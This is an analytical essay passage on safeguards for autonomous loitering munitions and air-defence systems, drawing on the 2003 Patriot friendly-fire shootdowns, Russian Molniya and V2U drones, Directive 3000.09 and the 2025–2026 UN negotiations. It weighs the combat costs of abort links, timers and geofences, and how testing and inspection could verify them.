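The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, and there are two accounts of it. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. Reports from the same kind of radar and software do not independently confirm one another.

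Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado was lost, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. There was no missile where the track indicated one, but the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

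Hawley's account explains how operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary did not. Hawley also studied the incidents for the Army, though this version of the account dates from 2017, 14 years after the event. If Hawley's account is right, the standby setting was a crude way of making operators renew permission to fire, and it failed because one command both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. An engagement cap could fail in the same way if an operator could renew the weapon's authority to fire while meaning to do something else.

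### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and probably destroyed all of them. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

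Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%, one-twentieth of the false-alarm rate at the high threshold in the earlier example. This rate is only approximate, because some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. But two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

Hawley reports that tests before the shootdowns had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that developers had not fully fixed the problem and the operators' training did not cover it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing after the shootdowns said that exercises had already shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft, and recommended operating the system manually.

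### What changed after the shootdowns

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system and giving operators more control over Patriot. The British inquiry's reviewer wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The Army changed Patriot's software and increased oversight of decisions to fire. It also began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003.

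These changes did not solve the problem. In a 2006 test of the new software, Hawley found that simulated friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent". They were still occurring in tests by 2017, especially when operators faced situations outside their training, and the Army had not substantially lengthened that training. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Similar mistakes have occurred with other air-defence systems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

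The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain that authorization, so Hawley thought the order had effectively taken Patriot out of the war. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, and Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

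## What safeguards cost in combat

Suppose an army launches 100 loitering munitions, and 40 lose their radio link before they strike. Suppose also that operators should call off 5% of all attacks, because civilians have arrived or the target is not what it seemed. For simplicity, assume operators with a working link always spot these cases, and all other attacks succeed.

Of the 60 munitions that keep their link, 57 hit proper targets and the operators call off three. The other 40 continue under a stop-order design and abort under a permission design:

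| | Proper strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-order design | 95 | 2 |
| Permission design | 57 | 0 |

The permission design prevents two wrong strikes but also stops 38 proper ones, or 19 for each wrong strike prevented. It is worth having only if a wrong strike does more than 19 times as much harm as a proper strike does good.

### When the trade reverses

If p is the share of attacks that are wrong, the permission design is better when

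harm of a wrong strike ÷ value of a proper strike > (1 − p) ÷ p

| Share of attacks that are wrong | Proper strikes forgone | Wrong strikes prevented | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 99 |
| 5% | 38 | 2 | 19 |
| 20% | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 |

If every ten proper strikes save one soldier's life, the 38 forgone strikes would have saved about four soldiers. The permission design prevents two wrong strikes, so it saves lives overall if each would have killed three civilians, but leads to more deaths if each would have killed only one. This comparison counts a soldier's life and a civilian's as equal, which many people would reject.

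Losing more links increases the total at stake but does not change the break-even ratio. The ratio falls if the army can attack the same targets again. If later munitions hit half of the 38 targets, the real loss is 19 strikes and the ratio drops to 9.5.

The moment when the link fails matters even more. Suppose 30 of the 40 munitions lose their link during the final dive, when little can change, and 1% of their attacks are wrong. The other ten lose it while still circling, and 17% of their attacks are wrong. The total is still two wrong attacks, but aborting only the ten circling munitions prevents 1.7 of them and forgoes 8.3 proper strikes, compared with 38 if all 40 were aborted.

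These figures are invented, and the real share of wrong attacks among jammed munitions could be higher or lower than among the rest. An enemy tends to put jammers near things worth protecting, so a jammed munition may be close to a real target. But jamming can also disrupt its navigation and lead it to the wrong place.

### Three rules for a lost link

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sets out three rules that an army could give an uncrewed vehicle for when it loses contact:

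| Rule | Attacks | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that a human has already approved | Jamming and other non-lethal measures |
| Fail-dangerous | Only targets that a human has already approved | Limited lethal force |
| Fail-deadly | Any target that fits its instructions | Lethal force |

Scharre's "fail-safe" is looser than a permission design because it lets a munition hit an approved target after losing its link. In the example, the 30 diving munitions could finish their attacks, and the ten circling ones could also attack if an operator had already approved their targets. The design therefore needs an expiry time to prevent most of the wrong strikes.

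Scharre generally favours keeping a human involved, but concedes that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes put friendly forces at less risk overall. A unit about to be overrun by an armoured column might reasonably prefer such a rule.

### Munitions that need no link

The main military objection to requiring a live link is that armies often buy autonomous weapons to cope with jamming. An army gains little from an autonomous munition that aborts whenever the enemy jams it, and both sides in Ukraine have built munitions that continue their attack when jammed.

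The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, its operator locks it onto a target, and an onboard computer continues the attack if the link fails. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it. If the software switches to a different vehicle after the link fails, the operator can't correct it.

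Russia's V2U drone can reportedly select its own targets. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained a modem for the mobile phone network, while those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment. Without that equipment, the drones had no control signal for the enemy to jam, but Russian operators could not send them an abort order. A drone without communication equipment can still have a timer, a geofence or hold-fire software, though there appears to be no public evidence that the V2U has any of them.

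Scharre considered a similar idea, cutting the link to keep hackers out, and called it a strange choice because nobody could retake control if the weapon went wrong. Jamming is a better reason to cut the link than hacking, since a jammed link cannot carry an abort order anyway. But a jammer rarely covers the whole flight, so a receiver would still be useful for part of it.

In the best-known example of V2Us acting alone, someone may have redirected them. CSIS describes seven V2Us leaving their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, then circling and attacking together. But V2Us still had modems at that time, and *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, an operator could fly one by video.

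By the summer of 2026 the Molniya was changing in the same way. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described one that carried only a camera and a computer, without the usual control antenna, when it hit a Ukrainian facility (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*).

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove Russia lets AI choose the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from such a system. The evidence comes from one side in the war, although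 it includes recovered hardware.

Ukraine is moving in the same direction but apparently has not gone as far. Channel 24, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reported in August 2026 that Ukrainian forces increasingly use drones that can finish a mission after jamming cuts the link. The Khartiia brigade uses "Bumblebee" drones that can pick out a target, lock on and attack with or without a pilot, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

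### Predictable defaults

An enemy can exploit a safeguard without breaking it. Scharre calls this "behavioural hacking", which means using a system's predictable behaviour against it. If every munition of one type flies home when it loses its link, the enemy can jam a few, watch where they go and put guns along the route. If the munitions refuse to fire near civilian vehicles, the enemy can park tanks beside buses.

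Operators can make a munition's default behaviour harder to exploit by changing it for each mission. Selecting the behaviour at random on board the munition would make it even harder to exploit, but the army's own troops would not know which areas to avoid.

The enemy may also learn a weapon's rules from its wreck. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found the object-recognition software from the Zaporizhzhia drone unencrypted and readable. Anyone who can read such software can more easily design camouflage or decoys against it.

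A weapon without safeguards is still predictable. A munition that attacks anything resembling a lorry will attack a plywood one, and an enemy who knows this can make it waste its warhead. Decoys near the front might even draw it towards its own side. Predictability is therefore a good reason to avoid a simple default that never changes, but a poor reason to have no default.

### Weight and money

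Safeguards also add weight and cost money. The V2U's warhead weighs up to 3 kilograms, so every 150 grams of receiver, antenna and spare battery could mean a 5% smaller warhead. CSIS reports that a basic Molniya initially cost about $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link about $5,000. An army could buy 16 basic drones for the price of one upgraded drone, although the link accounts for only part of the difference.

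Self-destruction and self-deactivation are much cheaper. At the American estimate of under $20 per mine, they would add less than 7% to the cost of a basic Molniya.

Aborted attacks also cost less to replace when munitions are cheap. To get 95 proper strikes from a permission design that achieves 57 per 100 launches, the army has to launch about 167 munitions. The extra 67 would cost about $20,000 at the Molniya's initial price, or $10,000 for each wrong strike prevented. If they were Lancets, Russian loitering munitions that cost around $50,000 each, they would cost about $3.4 million, or $1.7 million for each wrong strike prevented.

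This calculation assumes that the targets don't move and that the later munitions lose their links no more often than the first 100. If a jammer next to the target blocks every link, sending more munitions achieves nothing. The army would have to destroy the jammer first or use a different weapon.

### Friendly fire and trust

An army that removes a safeguard may be the first to suffer the consequences. Scharre argues that people tend to make different mistakes, while weapons running identical software all make the same one. A single flaw could make a whole fleet attack friendly forces until its ammunition ran out.

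CNA, an American research organisation, argued in 2018 that common fears about AI weapons either went beyond what the technology could do or ignored the larger process through which armies use force. Planning and intelligence checks do prevent some mistakes, but they end at launch if the munition then chooses its own target. The point about technology is also less convincing since the V2U appeared.

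A weapon can disrupt operations without firing. Scharre says an autonomous weapon that stops responding is like a mad guard dog, because troops have to stay away from it whether or not it attacks. Troops may also attack the weapon. The day after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired on another Patriot whose radar had locked onto the F-16, destroying the radar but killing nobody.

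Commanders may also avoid a weapon they distrust, as some did with self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, and this can prevent more strikes than the safeguard would have. If commanders used the permission munitions on every suitable mission but the stop-order munitions on only half, the stop-order munitions would achieve 47.5 proper strikes for every 57 by the permission munitions. The stop-order munitions would achieve more proper strikes only if commanders used them on more than 60% of suitable missions.

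### Civilian harm

A working link can let a crew divert a weapon in the last seconds before impact. Scharre recounts that in the 1999 Kosovo war, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb towards a suspected Serbian radar, using video from the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture began to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

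El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that some experts argue AI weapons are safer, while the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes using them without human involvement. If software cut the share of wrong attacks from 5% to 1%, the break-even ratio would rise from 19 to 99 and the case for requiring a link would be much weaker. This is hard to achieve where soldiers travel in civilian vehicles. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that a drone can learn to recognize armour quite easily, but would struggle to tell a soldier's car from a civilian's unless it saw people in uniform getting in.

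Armies also value safeguards differently. One that gives little weight to enemy civilians will see almost no benefit in a safeguard that protects only them. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate targeting by humans. The risk of friendly fire gives every army a reason to keep some safeguards, but not necessarily the ones that protect civilians.

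### Weapons that fall into other hands

In the summer of 2014 ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and the American equipment of three Iraqi army divisions, including tanks and helicopters. It used some of this equipment to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, Zittrain (2014) proposed a permission design with a very long interval, in which supplied weapons would stop working after a set date unless they received a coded renewal by satellite.

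In a post on Slashdot, Zittrain suggested that tanks should need renewal every six months or so. If the renewal dates were spread evenly, about a third of the captured tanks would have expired in the two months between the fall of Mosul and the fall of the dam. With monthly renewal, all of them would have stopped working by then, but so would the tanks of an Iraqi unit cut off from its headquarters for a month.

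Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch: the army that receives the weapons, the country that supplies them, and the UN Security Council. Giving the switch to the receiving army protects the buyer against theft. If the supplier held it, the supplier could switch off an ally's weapons in the middle of a war, so many buyers would go elsewhere. Security Council control would rarely work, because permanent members could veto the switch's use.

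Zittrain acknowledged that an enemy might hack the switch, or that it might fail when needed. He also acknowledged that the switch might encourage governments to supply more weapons, which would leave the world worse off if thieves then found a way round it.

Zittrain also mentioned an earlier proposal to use GPS to make anti-aircraft missiles work only in a chosen region. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) objected that a cheap GPS jammer would disable a missile designed to shut down without GPS, while terrorists could use one that still worked without it anywhere. This objection is strong against a location check at the moment of firing but much weaker against a six-month renewal, because the enemy would have to block the signal for months.

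Expiry suits munitions because they often spend years in storage. It would stop thieves from using an old stockpile and would not affect a munition already in flight. But it does little to prevent the use of a munition captured at the front shortly after its renewal.

### Cheap and expensive safeguards

The safeguards differ widely in how many proper strikes they prevent:

| Safeguard | Proper strikes lost | Does it work without a link? |
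|---|---|---|
| Battery that runs out after the mission | Almost none | Yes |
| Time limit on the search | Those on targets that appear late | Yes |
| Keep-out area around friendly troops | Those inside the area and its buffer | Yes, if navigation is accurate |
| Receiver for abort orders | None, unless the enemy forges an order | No |
| Live link required until the dive | 8.3 per 100 munitions in the example | No |
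| Live link required until impact | 38 per 100 munitions in the example | No |

Time limits, geofences and lost-link behaviour barely reduce a weapon's combat effectiveness and still work under jamming, so an army has few good reasons to leave them out. They limit where a mistake can happen and for how long, but they cannot detect that a family has just walked up to the target. A live link can show an operator the family, but relying on one reduces combat effectiveness much more.

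Requiring a link prevents more proper strikes when an enemy can easily break the link. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. It automatically marks a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, and Scharre reports that an operator still has to approve each target. The operator is on the same base, so the link need not use radio. For uncrewed vehicles further away, Scharre suggests putting the operator in a crewed vehicle nearby, with a short-range link that resists jamming. If this cut the lost links in the example from 40 to 10, requiring a link until impact would prevent 9.5 proper strikes instead of 38.

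### Whether safeguards survive a war

Soldiers have a reason to remove a safeguard that prevents many strikes. If the example munitions struck unless ordered to stop, instead of waiting for permission, they would make two-thirds more proper strikes, and the switch might take only a change in software. Soldiers would gain almost nothing by removing a battery that runs out after the mission.

Some restraints are already largely optional. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission on their own, according to Just Security, so an army might drop the requirement for human approval just by changing its procedures.

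There appears to be no well-documented case of front-line troops stripping a self-destruct or abort device from an autonomous munition. The clearest examples of forgoing safeguards are decisions by manufacturers and governments. The V2U's manufacturer removed its modem within a few months, and Taiwan's navy fits self-destruct devices to its Hsiung Feng III missiles only for formal exercises. In an older example, Zittrain notes that tanks start with a switch rather than a key because soldiers can easily lose a key in battle, even though this makes a tank easier to steal.

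Designers can make a safeguard harder to remove by building it into a part the weapon needs, as with a mine whose fuze cannot fire without its battery. They can also require a digital signature from a senior headquarters before anyone changes a setting. The headquarters may want the change as much as the unit does, but a senior officer still has to approve it. This is harder to enforce on a drone like the Molniya, which volunteers first built in garages from commercial parts.

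American plans for large autonomous forces emphasize speed and cost. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and a memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange".

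The quoted mission does not mention safeguards, but this is weak evidence that the command will neglect them, since the memo is one page long and the Pentagon has a separate directive on autonomous weapons. Still, a command that has to win on cost will find a $20 timer much easier to justify than a live link that stops 38 proper strikes. The memo also set a 4 December deadline for sending the armed forces more detailed guidance, which could cover safeguards.

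## What the rules require and what testing can show

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The directive covers both weapons that select their own targets and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Because it is department policy rather than law, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. A UN draft contains more specific limits but is not binding.

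### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires a weapon to complete its engagement in the time its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The 2023 revision keeps this rule and adds a limit on geographic area.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon meets the rules | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
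| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
| Lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Mines | Excluded | Excluded |

"Sufficient confidence" is a weaker but more realistic requirement than "ensure", because tests can only put an upper limit on a failure rate. The directive gives no figure, unlike the American standard for destruct systems on test ranges, and leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. It makes one of those officials responsible for minimum reliability thresholds, so figures may exist elsewhere.

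The 2023 change from "seek" to "obtain" is small but useful. A jammed munition could meet the old wording by sending a request that nobody received, but it now has to end the engagement if it gets no input. The rule works like a permission design only after the munition has failed to keep to its limits, and until then the munition may continue without contact.

The 2023 definitions partly make up for the removal of the 2012 rule on lost links. Under them, a munition meant to choose its own targets when jammed counts as an autonomous weapon and normally needs senior approval. But officials can grant or refuse that approval, whereas the old rule prohibited the behaviour in any weapon classed as semi-autonomous. The department's 2021 safety guide still recommends against selecting new targets after an unexpected loss of communications.

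The 2023 glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and it specifically rules out the goal of eliminating them by never firing.

Both versions exclude mines, so the Gator's timer comes under the separate landmine policy. The Hornet also comes under that policy, although it listens for vehicles and attacks them without further human involvement, much as a loitering munition does.

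Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from this review if they fire only at objects, not people. The exemption probably covers Patriot, which killed three allied aircrew in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to pass the directive's tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules.

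### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. As of early December there appeared to be no public report that the department had issued the update, so it is unclear what will change or whether anything already has.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could support either looser or stricter rules. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone without a receiver would hardly meet that definition after launch. The memorandum is also meant to prevent companies from disabling AI that American forces depend on, which would rule out a kill switch controlled by the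 manufacturer.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update to the directive would shorten testing. He argued that an enemy might cause an American weapon to hit friendly troops or local civilians so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. He asked how the new directive would prevent such incidents and whether allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory.

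An area limit also doesn't stop drones from attacking unapproved vehicles inside it, a gap that the update could close. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The commander approved an attack on the formation, so it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for its individual tanks. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so a boundary wide enough to include all of them might enclose 314 square kilometres.

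Congress may put some of the directive's testing rules into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, provisions in the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. If the provisions became law, the department could not drop those duties by rewriting its own policy.

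### The UN draft of December 2025

The UN talks take place under the same convention as the 1996 protocol on land mines. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons, recommends several measures for keeping these weapons under human control. States should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
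- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention;
- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism;
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

This is close to a list of the safeguards that engineers already use, but "should" makes each of them a recommendation. The draft's next paragraph uses "must", but only to require that states take the measures into account in design and use. A government could consider a self-destruct timer, reject it as too heavy and still comply.

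Other parts of the draft are stricter. One paragraph prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. Using a munition with no limit on time or area might break that prohibition, even though the draft makes those limits optional.

The measure's "and/or" wording lets a state choose between an abort receiver, which an enemy can jam, and a self-destruct timer, which cannot react if civilians appear. Russia's V2U without a modem could comply with just a timer, and a drone with an abort receiver would not need a timer to comply. Changing "and/or" to "and" would require both, which would add some weight and give the enemy a receiver to attack.

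The draft also contains no numbers, unlike the 1996 protocol. Its perimeter can enclose a field or a province. "Timely" could mean two seconds for a munition in its final dive or an hour for one circling over the sea. Weapons differ too much for one figure to make much sense, but the rules could require a state to declare a maximum time, area and failure rate for each type.

The draft defines the weapons it covers as those that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair restored the word "identify" and added a clause to answer concerns that the word would narrow the definition. A government might still argue that a munition that attacks any moving object does not identify its target, which would exempt some of the least discriminating weapons from the rules.

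### The September version

The expert group adopted a final text on 4 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed to it, but it was not yet public two days later, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

On 1 September, the chair's draft still included limits on time, space and the number of engagements, as well as the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep them. It is unclear whether these limits, or the wording "and/or", survived the final days of talks.

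The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the wording moved to "control and human judgment" in the September talks. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. In another UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. On Turkey's reading, approval before launch could be enough.

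Austria complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that the final text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair called the agreement a "monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both descriptions may be fair, because any country can block a text that needs consensus.

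### The November 2026 review conference

Countries met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Most supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference ended on the morning of 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not launch treaty negotiations.

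The proposal became weaker during the night. At about 2 a.m. it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, although the instrument's legal force was already undecided. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, but the account of the final hours mostly concerns Russian objections.

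Russia had told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that humans should control them but wanted each state to decide how. The United States also opposes a new binding instrument and argues that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report published by ThePrint in March. Its own directive already includes time and area limits, so the United States may object more to a binding treaty than to those limits.

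Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. Austria argued that another round of discussions would not settle the remaining disagreements. It also cited a call by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross to conclude negotiations as soon as possible.

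Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. The result might resemble the ban on cluster munitions, which has clear conditions but which neither country has joined. An agreement within the convention might include both countries but would probably have weaker rules.

### How anyone could check

The December draft does not provide for outside inspections. It encourages states to share their practices for legal reviews and requires them to investigate possible violations themselves. In the United States, too, outsiders know little about how officials apply the rules, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported.

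A treaty could allow inspectors to examine the hardware. They could check whether a munition has an abort receiver, a separate timer or a fuze that needs battery power. They would not have to open every one. If a state had left the timer out of 5% of its stock, inspectors who opened 60 munitions at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Refitting thousands of munitions after the inspectors left would take time and leave evidence. The closest thing to such an inspection today is one side examining the other's wrecks, which is how investigators learned that later V2Us had no modem.

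Software limits are much harder to check because a technician can change them without touching the hardware. Raising a time limit from 30 minutes to 30 days may mean editing one number, and an army could load the change onto its whole stock after the inspection. The 2023 directive requires testers to show that a weapon's autonomy software can be reprogrammed rapidly, which helps engineers correct mistakes but also lets people remove limits.

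Inspectors could compare a munition's software with an approved version, without reading the secret code, by using a cryptographic hash. This is a short number calculated from the whole program, and changing even one digit of the program changes the hash. Operators change the boundary and search time for every mission, so the hash would have to cover the maximum values that the program accepts, not the settings for one flight. Altered software could also report the approved hash, so inspectors would need a way to read the memory without relying on that software.

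The outer limits would be safer in a part that software cannot change. A separate timer could cut power to the fuze after three hours, whatever the main computer was doing. An inspector could also see the limit, though the army could no longer extend it in an emergency.

Test records could show whether a state had tried the safeguards under jamming and with old batteries. But they would not show what soldiers later loaded onto the weapon, and a state can leave out the failures. A more useful record would list every test flight, including those the engineers discarded, and identify the software version used.

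Logs from actual missions would be better evidence, but most loitering munitions destroy theirs when they explode. A munition could transmit its log before impact, though jamming might block the transmission. A log can also repeat the weapon's errors. If spoofing draws a munition out of its zone, for example, the log will still show positions inside the zone.

The army that fired the weapon would normally hold the logs. It could make later edits detectable by linking each entry to the previous one with a hash, but an investigator would also need to know how many weapons the army launched to notice a missing log. Launch records can be missing even when no one meant to hide them, as with the unrecorded Gator missions of the Gulf War.

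### What a test has to include

A fail-safe normally does nothing, so engineers learn little about it from ordinary flights, just as Norway's M85 trials barely tested the bomblet's backup. To test a backup properly, they have to disable the main mechanism and repeat the test many times.

Tests also have to combine faults. If a munition faces ten common problems, such as a lost link, jammed navigation, extreme cold and a weak battery, there are 45 possible pairs. By the rule of three, showing that the safeguard fails less than 5% of the time under each pair takes about 60 failure-free flights per pair, or 2,700 in all. If each flight used up a munition, this would cost $135 million with $50,000 Lancets but only $810,000 with basic Molniyas at $300 each. Cheap munitions are therefore easier to test thoroughly, although their makers may have less reason to do so.

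Most armies would not pay to test every combination of faults, so engineers should start with those that tend to occur together. A single jammer can block the link and satellite navigation at once, and cold can affect both a battery and a timer. The timing of a fault also matters. The MQ-9 that crashed in Japan kept flying when it lost its link and crashed after regaining it.

Simulations can cover many more combinations, but only those that somebody thought to include. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues from experience with self-driving cars that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden faults. Cummings recommends building physical test ranges for military AI and agreeing on standard test methods internationally. The December UN draft mentions "realistic simulations" as part of testing, but not test ranges.

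Deliberate interference needs a different kind of test because an enemy chooses which faults to cause. If a geofence survives 1,000 flights under random jamming, the rule of three puts its failure rate under those conditions below about 0.3%. But if one pattern of slow spoofing defeats the geofence, an enemy who discovers that pattern can use it every time. The testers need a separate team to try to defeat the safeguard, with captured examples of the weapon and time to learn from failed attempts. The team's results are better expressed as the equipment and time it needed than as a percentage.

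Both versions of the directive require weapons to work against adversaries who adapt, and the 2023 version adds that these adversaries will take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The standard is sensible as long as the testers who attack the safeguard do not work for the office that wants to buy the weapon.

Tests should also include old munitions. Engineers can take them from the oldest batches in storage, including those from the hottest and dampest depots. For a new design, they can heat samples to speed up ageing. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed for every 10°C rise, so a year at 20°C above the normal storage temperature might imitate four years of normal storage. Heating does not reproduce years of vibration in lorries or damage from moisture. Stored maps also become outdated, and encryption keys may expire.

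The test crews should be ordinary soldiers who are tired and short of time, not the manufacturer's engineers. They should enter the boundaries and time limits themselves while the testers count their mistakes. The testers should introduce some faults without warning, because a pilot who knows that the link will fail in the next minute is ready for it, and the crews at Nogales and Kanoya were not ready.

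A complete test also counts needless stops, because a munition that aborts every flight would pass any test that looked only for wrong strikes.

### Why a good result may not carry over

A safeguard's overall failure rate depends on where people use it. Suppose a munition navigates by camera and its geofence fails on 0.1% of flights over farmland but 10% over snow. On a range where 5% of the flights are over snow, the overall rate is

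0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

In a northern winter, when 90% of flights are over snow, the same munition fails on 9% of flights. The range test was accurate, but its average came from a different mix of conditions. Separate results for farmland and snow would have shown the commander this risk.

Even separate results cover only the conditions the engineers tried. The 2023 directive partly deals with this by requiring a new senior review if a weapon's software, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. It doesn't define "substantially", so officials have to judge whether a move from desert to forest counts. It also requires the armed forces to monitor such changes after fielding, which may be difficult in a war where the enemy changes its jamming within weeks.

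New software raises the same problem even if the location doesn't change. Proving 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 flights, so repeating them for every monthly update would take about 36,000 flights a year. The 2012 directive required testers to check any later change and run the software's safety tests again. The 2023 version also requires checks, but it calls for "appropriate" testing and gives the Pentagon's testing director more say over how much testing is done.

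For a timer or a geofence, engineers can avoid much of this repeated testing by using a separate monitor like NASA's Safeguard. Earlier tests of the monitor remain useful as long as its sensors, its limits and the aircraft's handling have not changed. Engineers most want to keep updating the software that decides whether a vehicle is military, but that software needs new tests after every update.
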